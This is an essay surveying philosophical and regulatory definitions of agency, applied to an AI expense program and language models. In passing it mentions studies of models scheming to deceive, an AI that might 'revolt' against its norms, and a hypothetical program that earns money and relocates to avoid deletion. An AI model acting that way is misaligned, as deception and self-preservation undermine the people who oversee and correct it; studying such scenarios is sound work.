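The biological definition that excluded the expense program comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*. They reviewed definitions from AI and robotics and found that many relied on words like "action" and "goal", which need explaining just as much as "agent" does. From what the definitions had in common, Barandiaran and colleagues derived three conditions:

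- Individuality. The system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so.
- Interactional asymmetry. The system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
- Normativity. The system regulates this activity according to norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

The individuality condition conflicts with the claim by Abel and colleagues that drawing a boundary around an agent always involves an arbitrary choice. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that this is true of many things. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A robot comes only slightly closer to marking itself off, because its parts hold together mechanically but its designer decides what counts as working properly. They argue that agents can't all be like this. If every agent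 needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on forever. This is a good argument that some agents mark themselves off, but it doesn't show that every agent must, because a person could end the regress and then pick out a robot as an agent.

Interactional asymmetry is hard to define. If it means that the agent provides the energy for what it does, then a cell that pumps ions through its membrane qualifies and a cell that bursts because water has rushed in does not. But a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with tiny movements, and it still seems to be doing something.

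A movement also isn't an action just because it starts inside the system. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, gives the example of a person with Parkinson's disease, whose tremors start inside her but aren't her actions because they don't serve anything she values. Asymmetry therefore depends partly on normativity.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) shows how a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets the conditions. It has individuality because its metabolism produces its parts, including the membrane that separates it from everything else. Because it has to keep rebuilding itself, sugar, which feeds it, is good for it, and poisons, which damage its membrane, are bad. Nobody assigned it these norms. It meets the asymmetry condition by swimming to where there is more sugar and absorbing it, which changes its relation to its surroundings in its own favour.

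A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Tomczyk discusses two ways to exclude it. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee requires an agent to select between alternatives. Di Paolo requires it to be adaptive, meaning that it can improve its situation when conditions worsen. The bacterium meets this requirement because it can leave a place where the sugar has run out, while the flame has no way to get more wax.

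Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They say such an organisation needn't be a living organism, so their definition is broader than the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of it, which mentions metabolism. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

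Barandiaran and Almendros think that in humans, habits can do what metabolism does for a bacterium. A philosopher's habits of reading, writing and arguing sustain each other and make her a philosopher. She then judges her own paragraphs by the norms of philosophy. If she stopped, that identity would fade, even though her body would be fine.

### Applying the conditions to a language model

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models would easily count as agents if having a mind meant drawing inferences from representations of the world. They reject that theory and test ChatGPT against the three conditions.

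They conclude that it fails the individuality condition because people built it and keep it running. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

Barandiaran and Almendros also think ChatGPT fails to meet the normativity requirement. An organism falls apart unless it acts, but the model faces no such risk. During training, a formula measures how wrong its outputs are, but engineers chose that formula and the model doesn't depend on it to survive. The outputs still look purposeful, and Barandiaran and Almendros attribute this to the training data, which is largely text that people wrote for some purpose.

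As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look for them. This is less convincing than the rest of their argument because, as they mention, developers now often build self-checking into models that reason at length before answering. Such a model may well correct a sum without being asked. But their main point was that a model has nothing at stake, and that can be true however thoroughly it checks its work.

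The result for asymmetry is mixed. The model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it keeps no internal record of what it has processed. However, its output feeds back into its input, so it partly shapes what it does next.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model isn't an autonomous agent. They call it an automaton, which can carry out long tasks without supervision but can't set its own norms. They also describe it as a "library-that-talks", since it makes a huge body of human writing available in conversation. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had described such systems as agency without intelligence, but they think the systems have intelligence without agency. They add that the lack of agency may be an intentional safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms could also revolt.

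### What tools, memory and further training change

This verdict is about the model, but an AI agent includes other components. Barandiaran and Almendros consider five additions: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and cooperation with other AI agents. They compare a bare model with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. Notes help the expense program similarly. If it records on Monday that a hotel bill is missing, it can ask for the bill on Tuesday without a reminder from the employee.

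Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such additions increase asymmetry, because more of what happens next depends on the system. But they don't think the additions provide individuality or normativity, and this seems mostly right. Saving a file doesn't make the program produce or maintain its own parts. Planning divides the goal of getting the claim paid into smaller goals, but the program would lose nothing if the claim were never paid. The comparison with Leonard in fact supports their view, since he was a living person with concerns of his own before he wrote any notes.

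A language model's own activity can change it during further training, although Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model isn't even directly affected by what it does. Their claim holds while people are using the model, because its parameters stay fixed, but their own description of Constitutional AI provides a counterexample. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and training then makes it more likely to produce the rewritten answers.

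If such training never stopped, the model would be partly a product of its own activity, a little like the philosopher with her habits. This would weaken the objection about individuality more than the one about normativity, because people wrote the principles and the model wouldn't disintegrate if it violated them.

Researchers at the IVADO symposium in May 2026 disagreed about how much the remaining gap matters. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports that Barandiaran defended the three conditions and described current AI as intelligence without agency. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, used almost the same conditions but found rudimentary forms of all three in programs that learn from rewards, because such programs influence their environment and adjust their behaviour to outcomes. These forms are limited because designers specify the goal and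 set the boundary between the program and its environment. She concluded that artificial systems have agency-like capacities to varying degrees.

Several speakers relied on the fact that AI systems get their goals from someone else. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people use AI at work, drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an internal source of purpose, and artefacts, which get their purposes from outside. The philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want.

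Sebo's warning is a problem for anyone who excludes AI systems from agency because of where their goals came from, since the bacterium didn't choose to need sugar either. A better argument for enactivists is that the bacterium's survival depends on finding sugar, however that need arose. This argument concerns what a system is like now, so it applies equally to organisms and machines.

### Whether the definition excludes machines by stipulation

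Although the definition is modelled on bacteria, its wording doesn't exclude software. Tomczyk points out that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that a person combined with a device, or an organised group, can meet them. Such a combination isn't alive as a whole, but its living members make it self-maintaining. She expects that an artificial agent, if anyone ever builds one, will work just like an organism without being alive in the biological sense. Barandiaran and Almendros also see no reason to rule out digital forms of agency, although they suspect that systems like today's language models may never have the kind of living body that some requirements call for.

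An expense program might have to support itself. It charges companies for each claim it files and uses the money to rent the computer it runs on. If its balance reaches zero, the hosting company deletes it. When money is short, it looks for new clients and moves to a cheaper computer. This program keeps itself in existence by regulating its exchanges with its environment, and it can fail by a standard that affects whether it continues to exist.

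Barandiaran and colleagues could object that the program buys its parts rather than building them as a bacterium does, and that a copy of its code might sit unharmed on a disk for years, while an organism is constantly at risk of decay. These differences are real, but it is unclear why they should determine whether the program acts. The definition therefore doesn't exclude machines by stipulation, though it might if "sustaining itself" had to mean chemical self-production.

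Human beings raise a different difficulty, because someone on a hunger strike deliberately acts against her body's survival. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that she is preserving her identity as a protester, which consists of habits and commitments. This is plausible, but it makes the definition less strict. If an identity can consist of patterns of behaviour that reinforce each other, critics can ask why software couldn't have one.

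The condition also has to be useful. It probably is for a biologist, who can infer a good deal from knowing that a thing must keep rebuilding itself, including that it needs energy and that some surroundings will kill it. It is of little use to a bank that wants to know whether a program will keep trying to transfer money after a failed attempt, because the program may persist for days without needing to maintain anything.

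### Latour on making a difference

Enactivists also take relations into account. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a writer whose software keeps suggesting the next words, based on her earlier documents. She may accept a sentence as her own without having written it, and her intention forms partly through her exchange with the software. They call this "midtended" agency. But they still count only the writer as an agent, because only she maintains herself, a requirement that relational theorists drop.

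The most permissive relational theorist is the sociologist Bruno Latour, a founder of actor-network theory, who held that an agent is whatever makes a difference to what happens. He complained that if only beings with intentions can act, nobody can explain how a hammer, a basket or a door closer does anything. His definition lets sociologists investigate what shapes people's behaviour without first deciding which things can. But it's about as broad as the sense of "agent" in "cleaning agent". Under this definition, a stapler that made a difference to the expense claim is an agent too, so calling the program an agent means only that it made a difference.

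### Agency as impact

A more recent account, agency as impact, narrows Latour's idea. It is an openly practical redesign of the concept, meant to explain how people and machines work together and to help govern the machines. The case for it starts with three objections to capacity-based accounts, which define agency by abilities that a thing has in itself:

- People and technology often produce decisions together. An operator who spots an incoming missile on a radar screen couldn't have done it alone, and neither could the radar, so the decision doesn't come from the abilities of either one.
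- Working with machines can weaken people's abilities. People tend to trust automated advice over their own senses, and they lose skills that they no longer practise.
- The abilities that philosophers associate with agency may not determine what a person does. Someone who supervises a machine can reason well, but she can also get tired, frightened or distracted.

These are good objections to policies that put a human "in the loop" because humans can reason, since she may not actually reason once she is there. Participants at the IVADO symposium shared this worry, because people may gradually start to defer to a system that is usually right.

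The objections are less convincing against a definition of agency. A tired supervisor who approves everything still has the capacity to act, even if she isn't using it well. Anyone who objects that machines weaken the abilities needed for agency has already accepted that agency needs them. The objection about joint decisions is stronger, but it may only show that the operator and the radar together have an ability that neither has alone.

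Under the new definition, an agent is anything whose impact people experience and that plays a part in what they do. An asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way isn't an agent, because it makes no difference to any human activity. A die is an agent when someone rolls it to decide where to go. An ultrasound machine is an agent for a doctor who relies on its images but not for a doctor who disregards them, even if the images are identical.

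Many relational theories attribute agency only to a combination of people and technology, never to its members. But each combination can be part of a larger one. A radar and its operator belong to a military unit, the unit belongs to an army, and the army may belong to an alliance. The only agent left is then the largest combination, which is too big to help someone find out what went wrong. Defining agency as impact avoids this problem by allowing agents at every level. The radar is an agent because it influences the operator, and the two together are an agent because they influence the commander.

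The account also allows degrees of agency, which depend on how much impact a thing has and on the channel through which it has that impact. There are six channels, and a disputed hotel bill could involve all of them:

| Channel | What it involves | In the expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | deciding what to achieve | the employee wants her money back |
| Sensation | gathering information | the program reads the receipt |
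| Evaluation | interpreting the information | the program compares the charge with the nightly cap |
| Action | changing something | the program submits the claim |
| Design | making the technology | engineers choose which tools the program can use |
| Regulation | setting norms | managers write the expense policy |

People have traditionally assumed that whoever sets the goal has the most agency, as when a commander orders a soldier to shoot. AI may change this by making sensation and evaluation more important. If a doctor simply follows a diagnostic system's recommendation, the system has more agency than she does, even though she officially makes the decision.

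This is a helpful way to find out who or what influenced a result, and it shows that the person who clicks "approve" may have contributed very little. As a definition of agency, though, it includes too much and leaves out too much. It counts a die as an agent but excludes a hermit on a distant planet who spends her life thinking and planning, because no human has ever come across her. Under this definition, a technician whose advice everyone ignores has less agency than a technician at another company who gives the same advice to managers who listen.

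Defenders of the account accept these results because they want a concept for governing technology. They grant that capacity-based accounts are better suited to human rights, which people have whether or not anyone listens to them. But then it isn't clear why they should call the new concept agency. "Influence" would describe the die and the ultrasound machine just as well, and nobody would be tempted to infer that the die had acted as a person does.

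### Agency as accountability

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, also think agency is relational, but they require more of an agent than making a difference to the outcome. They criticise Latour for leaving aside questions of power and accountability. Following the sociologist Monica Casper, they warn that people can use talk of non-human agency to distract from the humans in charge.

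Some researchers treat agency as a social relation, a status that people give each other and sometimes give to things. They therefore ask how people come to treat something as an agent, as Alan Turing asked whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. In one experiment they cite, some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent afterwards and others didn't.

Timaite and Castelle describe this status using two dimensions from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability depends on those others, who evaluate what someone does through praise, blame or requests for reasons, and treat her as entitled or obliged to do certain things.

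Timaite and Castelle applied this scheme to six definitions of agents from AI research in the mid-1990s, including Russell and Norvig's. All six included control and the ability to design behaviour for a purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability. He thought that an agent whose actions help another may expect the favour to be returned. None of the six mentioned praise, blame or entitlement.

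Timaite and Castelle suggest three questions for people who use AI agents today:

- Would you blame or praise it? They think this would be pointless, because current models can't keep learning from what happens to them.
- Can it answer for what it did? Its explanations may have little to do with what caused the earlier output.
- Would you give it a gift and expect something in return? Exchanging gifts creates obligations in many societies, and they expect the idea of exchanging them with software to sound absurd.

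They conclude that AI agents are much discussed but have little agency. The question about blame is perhaps the weakest, because an AI agent that saves notes can carry a correction over to its next task. Still, the employee could achieve this by correcting the program politely, without thinking that it deserved blame.

Timaite and Castelle's definition may count too few things as agents, whereas Latour's counts too many. They object that some philosophical accounts risk excluding children by basing the standard on adult thinking. Their own standard, accountability, has the same problem, since infants act without being answerable for what they do.

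Under these definitions, whether a system is an agent also depends on who is observing it. Some researchers give a language model a goal that requires deceiving someone, then study its outputs for signs of scheming. Timaite and Castelle say these models are agents, but only for the researchers, who have already treated them as having duties and as answerable for their outputs. So the same model can be an agent in one laboratory but not in another, even if it behaves the same way in both.

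A more serious problem is that people can be wrong about who is an agent. At the symposium, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel discussed what Peter Strawson called the participant stance, in which we treat others as able to explain themselves and apologise. Morin-Martel fears that as chatbots become harder to tell from humans, people will start to stop taking this stance toward humans as well. Suppose a customer mistakes a human clerk for a chatbot and treats her as one. If agency were only what others attribute, the clerk wouldn't be an agent for this customer, and he wouldn't be wrong about her agency.

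Timaite and Castelle can reply that no single customer decides whether the clerk is an agent. They expect talk of AI agency to become coherent only when people or laws consistently hold such systems accountable. They compare this to a licence, like the permission to operate driverless cars that California has both granted and revoked. This reply handles the case of the clerk, because society as a whole treats the clerk as accountable. But whole societies have also denied that some of their members could answer for themselves. Those people rightly objected that others had failed to recognise abilities they already had.

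## Thresholds, degrees and dimensions of agency

A definition of agency can take three forms. It can set a threshold that separates agents from everything else, as the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues do. It can rank things on a single scale by how much agency they have. It can also score them on several dimensions and keep the scores separate. Someone could therefore use the same observations of the expense program to report that it is an agent, that it has more agency than last year's version, or that it files claims without approval but can't plan beyond the current trip. A court may need a yes or no, while an engineer would learn more from the separate scores.

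### A threshold that depends on the level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three conditions for being an agent:

- Interactivity. The system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy. It can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability. It can change the rules by which its state changes.

These conditions don't mention a mind or a body. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) points out that they don't mention goals either, although people usually build artificial systems to achieve something.

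A system meets the conditions only at a given level of abstraction, which is the set of features someone has chosen to describe it by. Suppose the employee's description covers only what she sends the expense program and what she gets back. The program reminds her about a missing hotel bill although she hasn't written to it, so it has changed its state without a stimulus. After she corrects it twice, it starts filing hotel breakfasts as meals, so its rules seem to have changed. At her level, the program meets all three conditions. The engineer's description also includes a timer, a file of saved notes and the model's fixed parameters. At his level, the timer prompted the reminder, and the model processed a longer file of notes by the same rules as before, so the program fails the conditions for autonomy and adaptability.

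Neither has made a mistake. As with the reference frames of Abel and colleagues, people have to agree on a level before the threshold can settle a dispute. Floridi and Sanders were aware that their method raises a worry about relativism, which they discuss briefly in a companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004).

One response is to trust the designer's description over the user's. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* does this when it disputes Floridi and Sanders's further claim that artificial agents without minds can be moral agents. Its example is an artificial agent that runs on a table of instructions. If nothing can modify the table, the designer can see a difference from human agents that the user can't, and the paper concludes that such a system isn't a moral agent.

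This may be right about moral agency, but as a general rule it would exclude too much, because people may also turn out to follow fixed rules when described in enough detail. It seems better to choose the level of description to suit the purpose. Someone who has to repair the program needs to know about the timer, but someone doesn't need to if she only wants to know whether the program will contact her unprompted.

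### History, repertoire and environment

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look for a threshold that humans and higher animals pass and that a machine could pass too, so they require neither life nor consciousness. They start from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. In their model, three factors always influence what is up to an agent:

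- Its accessible history, meaning what this individual has learned and achieved over time.
- Its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which it can add to.
- Its external environment, meaning everything that isn't part of the agent.

The agent's actions change these factors in turn. A capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to get food by cracking things open with a stone. It now has a larger repertoire and a different history, and it may form a new goal, such as cracking open objects that it has never seen another monkey open. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think all autonomous systems pursue goals that a designer or evolution gave them, but only agents develop further goals of their own.

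This definition excludes single-celled organisms. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that such an organism's reaction to light seems to depend entirely on its kind, not on what the individual has learned. The bacterium, the model agent for Barandiaran and colleagues, is therefore not an agent under this definition.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil applied their threshold to two designs from 2023. One of them, Coscientist, combined a language model with four modules, which let it search the web, read documentation, run Python code and operate laboratory equipment. It could look up a chemical reaction, calculate the quantities and carry out the experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil didn't count it as an agent, because it couldn't add to its four modules and its memory was reset after every experiment.

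The other design used a language model to control the characters in a simulated town. Each character started with a paragraph about its identity, kept a growing record of events and used it to plan its day. One character, whom the researchers had prompted to organise a Valentine's party, invited nine others. Three of them invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil held that these characters fit their model inside the simulation, but doubted that the design would work as well in an open world. They suggested combining it with Coscientist's modules, and expected that systems meeting their threshold might exist by the time their paper came out.

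The model doesn't draw as sharp a line as these verdicts suggest. One of Coscientist's modules ran code that the language model had written, so one could argue that Coscientist was able to add to its repertoire. History is also a matter of degree, and the model doesn't specify how much is enough. A program that keeps its notes for a year has more history than one that deletes them every week.

Symons and Abumusab recommend studying the agency of language models in terms of dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold against this approach. They argue that people treat agents in a categorically different way. In their view, we rely on machines but trust agents like us, and a system that merely resembles an agent still needs fail-safes. This isn't a very good argument, because trust also comes in degrees. An employer might let a new accountant approve payments of up to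 £500 and raise the limit after a year. Her payments need checking too, though nobody doubts that she is an agent.

### Increasing agency without a dividing line

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to give a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without anyone specifying how.
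- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on each other over time, or predicts the distant future.

For example, someone who uses a search engine to review the literature on a topic has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A system that needs only the topic and does the rest has more agency than the search engine. Chan and colleagues want people to anticipate the harms that such systems could cause, and to stop assuming that developers fully control what they build. People can do both if they know that agency is increasing, without deciding when it began.

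Chan and colleagues don't stick to this entirely. They write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because the robots operate only within the factory and affect only the product. That is a yes-or-no verdict, and the four characteristics have no cut-off that would justify it. A factory robot also rates high on directness of impact, since it changes the product without anyone's help.

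The list also isn't a single scale yet. If a new version of the expense program plans further ahead but needs an employee to approve every claim, someone has to decide how to weigh planning against directness before saying whether the program's agency has increased.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung avoids this decision by keeping the scores separate. He takes planning and a version of directness, which he calls efficacy, from Chan and colleagues, and describes each system by its levels on five dimensions:

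| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeks or maintains certain states in many situations and despite disturbance | calculates the value of actions from their likely outcomes |
| Autonomy | starts its own behaviour without a prompt | relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop goals its designer didn't intend |
| Efficacy | acts on an environment itself, even if the environment is virtual or a human supervises | acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
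| Planning | has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching later ones | makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | has beliefs that are reasons for the system itself | reflects on its reasons and endorses or revises them |

The two levels of intentionality may be the same, because reflection is the only way Dung describes for beliefs to become a system's own reasons. The other levels are easier to tell apart. All animals have minimal autonomy, and so do computer-controlled opponents in a video game, because they keep acting without prompting. A cat has a high level of autonomy, because it behaves in varied ways and acquires new preferences during its life.

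A profile can distinguish systems that a threshold would group together. Butlin's model-free mouse has minimal planning but low goal-directedness, because it has learned to act for a later reward without calculating the value of outcomes. On Dung's account, a language model without tools has the goal of predicting text accurately. But it has no autonomy, because it responds only when prompted, and no efficacy, because a person has to act on its answers.

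Dung treats goal-directedness as the basis for the other dimensions of agency. Planning and acting for reasons require goals, and so does efficacy, since Dung counts only the effects of goal-directed behaviour. Autonomy is less clear, because a robot that chooses its movements at random needs nobody to start or steer it and so seems autonomous. Dung replies that real independence from outside control arguably means having one's own goals and pursuing them independently. He concludes that a system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on every dimension and isn't an agent.

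So even this account has a threshold, though a low one. All living things and chess engines pass it, and a thermostat presumably does too, because it maintains a temperature in all sorts of weather. Knowing that something is an agent in Dung's sense therefore tells you very little, and nearly all the information is in its profile.

Above this minimum, Dung considers the other four dimensions conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the others. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, even though they score high on everything else. One could object that such a patient can still make decisions as well as before and has lost only the means to carry them out. A device that let her run her household with her eyes would raise her efficacy,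 though she would be the same person. Efficacy seems to describe an agent together with its surroundings, which is useful for judging what it might do but odd in an account of its capacities.

### How the dimensions follow from the purpose

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions of agency, including autonomy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy levels from those engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 1, a system can do a single task by itself. At level 3, it does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating goals without limit. Generality ranges from a single task to all human cognitive tasks.

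The table below shows roughly how their dimensions correspond to the others.

| What it measures | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | goal-directedness | goal-directedness | goal complexity |
| Acting without direction | underspecification | autonomy | autonomy |
| Affecting the world | directness of impact | efficacy | efficacy |
| Planning ahead | long-term planning | planning | part of goal complexity |
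| Acting for reasons | none | intentionality | none |
| Range of tasks | none | none | generality |

"Autonomy" can mean different things in different definitions. A driverless taxi scores 4 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it drives itself and needs help only in unusual cases. But if it stays parked until a passenger books it, it arguably lacks even minimal autonomy in Dung's sense, since he says the same of ChatGPT, which waits for a prompt.

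Dung also disagrees with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel about the efficacy of a chatbot without tools. Dung gives it none, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 because its answers influence what people think and decide. Their score combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system with limited control over physical objects and one with nearly complete control over a simulation both get a 3. They describe these scores as rough initial guidance, which is sensible because it is hard to see why those two should be equal.

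Most of the differences make sense given each account's purpose. Dung wants to compare humans, animals and machines, and acting for reasons is one of the main things that may set humans apart. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help regulators, who can rarely check whether a system reflects on its reasons but need to know how many sectors it could affect. Generality is reasonable for them to measure, but I think it is a poor criterion for agency itself, because a person who could only play chess would still be acting when she moved a piece. They acknowledge that not every definition they surveyed includes generality.

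### When one system has more agency than another

On Dung's account, "A has more agency than B" can be shorthand for a claim about a single dimension. Taken literally, the statement is true if A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule does not require weighting the dimensions, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

One way to compare two systems is to say that A has more agency than B if A is at least equal to B on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. This rule ranks only about 26% of pairs if each dimension has three equally likely levels (none, minimal and high) and the dimensions are independent. On one dimension, A is at least equal to B in six of the nine combinations of levels, a probability of 2/3. The probability that this holds on all five dimensions is (2/3)⁵ = 32/243. Subtracting the 1/243 chance that the two profiles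 are identical leaves 31/243 for A having more agency. B has the same chance, so the rule ranks 62 in 243 pairs.

The more precisely a profile describes systems, the less often it can be used to rank them. With three levels on each of eight dimensions, the share of pairs that can be ranked falls to about 8%. With five dimensions measured so finely that ties never occurred, it would be 6.25%.

The dimensions of real systems are probably not independent, so the true share may well be higher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give profiles for four systems, none of them recent:

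| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's rule ranks three of the six pairs on these scores. Claude has more agency than AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car has more than AlphaGo. The rule can't rank the car against Claude, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality.

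Adding up the scores would rank the car above Claude, by 14 to 13. But if generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18. Nothing in the profiles determines which weighting is right. Adding also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, but the levels only give an order.

Dung denies that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, so he doesn't regard the missing rankings as a defect. That seems right for many purposes. People can compare Canada and India by area or by population without deciding which is the bigger country overall. But the missing rankings become a problem when someone needs one to make a decision, such as an inspector who has time to examine only one of two systems.

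### Turning a profile into a yes or no

A law has to say which systems it covers, and a laboratory has to decide which systems may run unsupervised. Either can start from a profile, but the result depends heavily on how they convert it. Suppose a law used the four profiles above to decide which systems need a licence:

- If a system needs a licence when it scores at least 3 on every dimension, only Claude needs one. The driverless car is exempt because it can't do much besides drive.
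- If a total of 13 is enough, Claude and the car both need one.
- If a score of 3 on any dimension is enough, all four need one, including the program that only plays Go.

Exempting the car from a road safety law would be absurd, so the choice between these rules is not a technicality that legislators can leave until last.

Wissuchek and Zschech made a conversion of this kind. They scored AI systems from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions, four for cognitive agency (knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and alignment with norms) and four for environmental agency (perception, interactivity, mode of operation and use of context). A total of 6 or more in either set counts as high agency. Microsoft's Copilot Agents, which automate routine office tasks, scored 6 for environmental agency but 5 for cognitive agency, so they were classified as "task agents" rather than "complex agents". One more point for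 self-improvement would have made them complex agents, and Wissuchek and Zschech list self-improvement among the dimensions that were hard to assess because companies publish so little. The label doesn't show how close the system was to the threshold or how uncertain its score was.

A total also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another, which can have perverse results. OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches for sources and writes reports, scored 7 for cognitive agency, including 2 for taking account of norms. A version that ignored norms altogether would score 5 and no longer count as having high cognitive agency. A safety rule that applied only to systems with high cognitive agency would therefore exempt the version that needed more supervision.

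Attaching different duties to different dimensions of agency loses less information than combining the dimensions into one score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system with little autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Systems that act on the physical world need thorough safety measures, and general ones may need rules that apply across sectors. Each duty still needs a cut-off, but a low score for generality no longer cancels out a high one for efficacy.

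One argument for thresholds is that people sometimes have to treat a system in one way or another. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are right about that, but people can set a threshold for a particular decision without putting one in the definition of agency. Legislators set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers without claiming that drunkenness begins there, and they can set a lower limit for pilots. Similarly, a company could require approval for any program that can spend more than £100, whether or not the program is an agent.

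A verdict can also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools, memory or a different deployment can change a system's profile even when the underlying model stays the same, and they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment. If the employer lets the expense program submit claims without approval, the program's efficacy rises, and an earlier exemption may no longer be justified.

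Researchers face the same problem when they decide which systems to count. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, uses the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues and includes systems that have a combination of them "to some significant degree". It reports that developers disclose a formal safety policy for only 19.4% of the systems it lists. That percentage depends on which systems the compilers include, so a stricter reading of "significant" could change it even if no developer published or withdrew a policy.

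## The criteria for choosing, and what to do when they conflict

Dung argues that a good account of agency has six virtues, and that his five-dimensional account has all six while many of its rivals don't. He doesn't claim that the five dimensions follow from the meaning of "agent". People can use the six virtues to compare any definitions of agency, including ones that Dung rejects.

### Dung's six virtues

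An account is origin-neutral if it lets things be agents however they came into existence, whether they evolved, like humans, or were founded or built, like companies and programs. An account that required an evolutionary past would exclude companies and programs before anyone had looked at what they do. Dung accepts that research may show that only evolved beings are agents, but objects to settling this by definition. Some philosophers, however, think that a thing's history partly determines whether it has a mind. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. He held that the copy would have no thoughts, because it had never learned what any of its words were about. On the standard theory, it then wouldn't be an agent. But this gives little support for excluding AI systems, since training gives a program a history too.

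Multiple realizability means that different materials and structures could support agency. Dung notes that children and adults can both be agents even though their brains differ. He also finds it implausible that a machine could behave and function exactly like a human without being an agent. An enactivist could ask whether a computer could ever function exactly like a human. A human body constantly rebuilds itself, and a machine that did everything a body does might have to be very like a body.

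Agency should also have a distinctive epistemic role, meaning that it should explain something that sentience, cognition or rationality doesn't. If being an agent mattered only because agents are probably rational, people could just talk about rationality. Dung argues that his concept is distinctive because it applies to different things than those concepts do. Bacteria are agents on his account but don't seem to be intelligent or sentient. This shows that the concepts differ, but not that agency explains anything.

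DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, argue that the concept of agency explains nothing in most of biology. They think natural selection accounts for why organisms tend to survive and reproduce, leaving nothing for agency to explain. One of their examples is the antechinus, a small marsupial whose males mate so frantically that they die soon afterwards. Biologists can check whether such males leave more offspring, but they can't tell by watching a male whether this behavior serves his goals. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne's target is too broad. He agrees that claiming natural selection can't explain agency would be bold and would require strong proof.

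The fourth virtue Dung lists is faithfulness to established usage. An account that strays too far may no longer explain what people wanted to explain, such as the difference between acting and merely behaving. Dung accepts departures if they bring proportionate advantages. If experts and the public disagree, he tends to side with the experts, because superficial features such as a robot's appearance influence whether people think it has a mind.

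But experts also use the word in different ways, so no account can be faithful to all of them. Each dimension of Dung's account comes from earlier work, which makes the account faithful in one sense, but doesn't make the combination an established usage.

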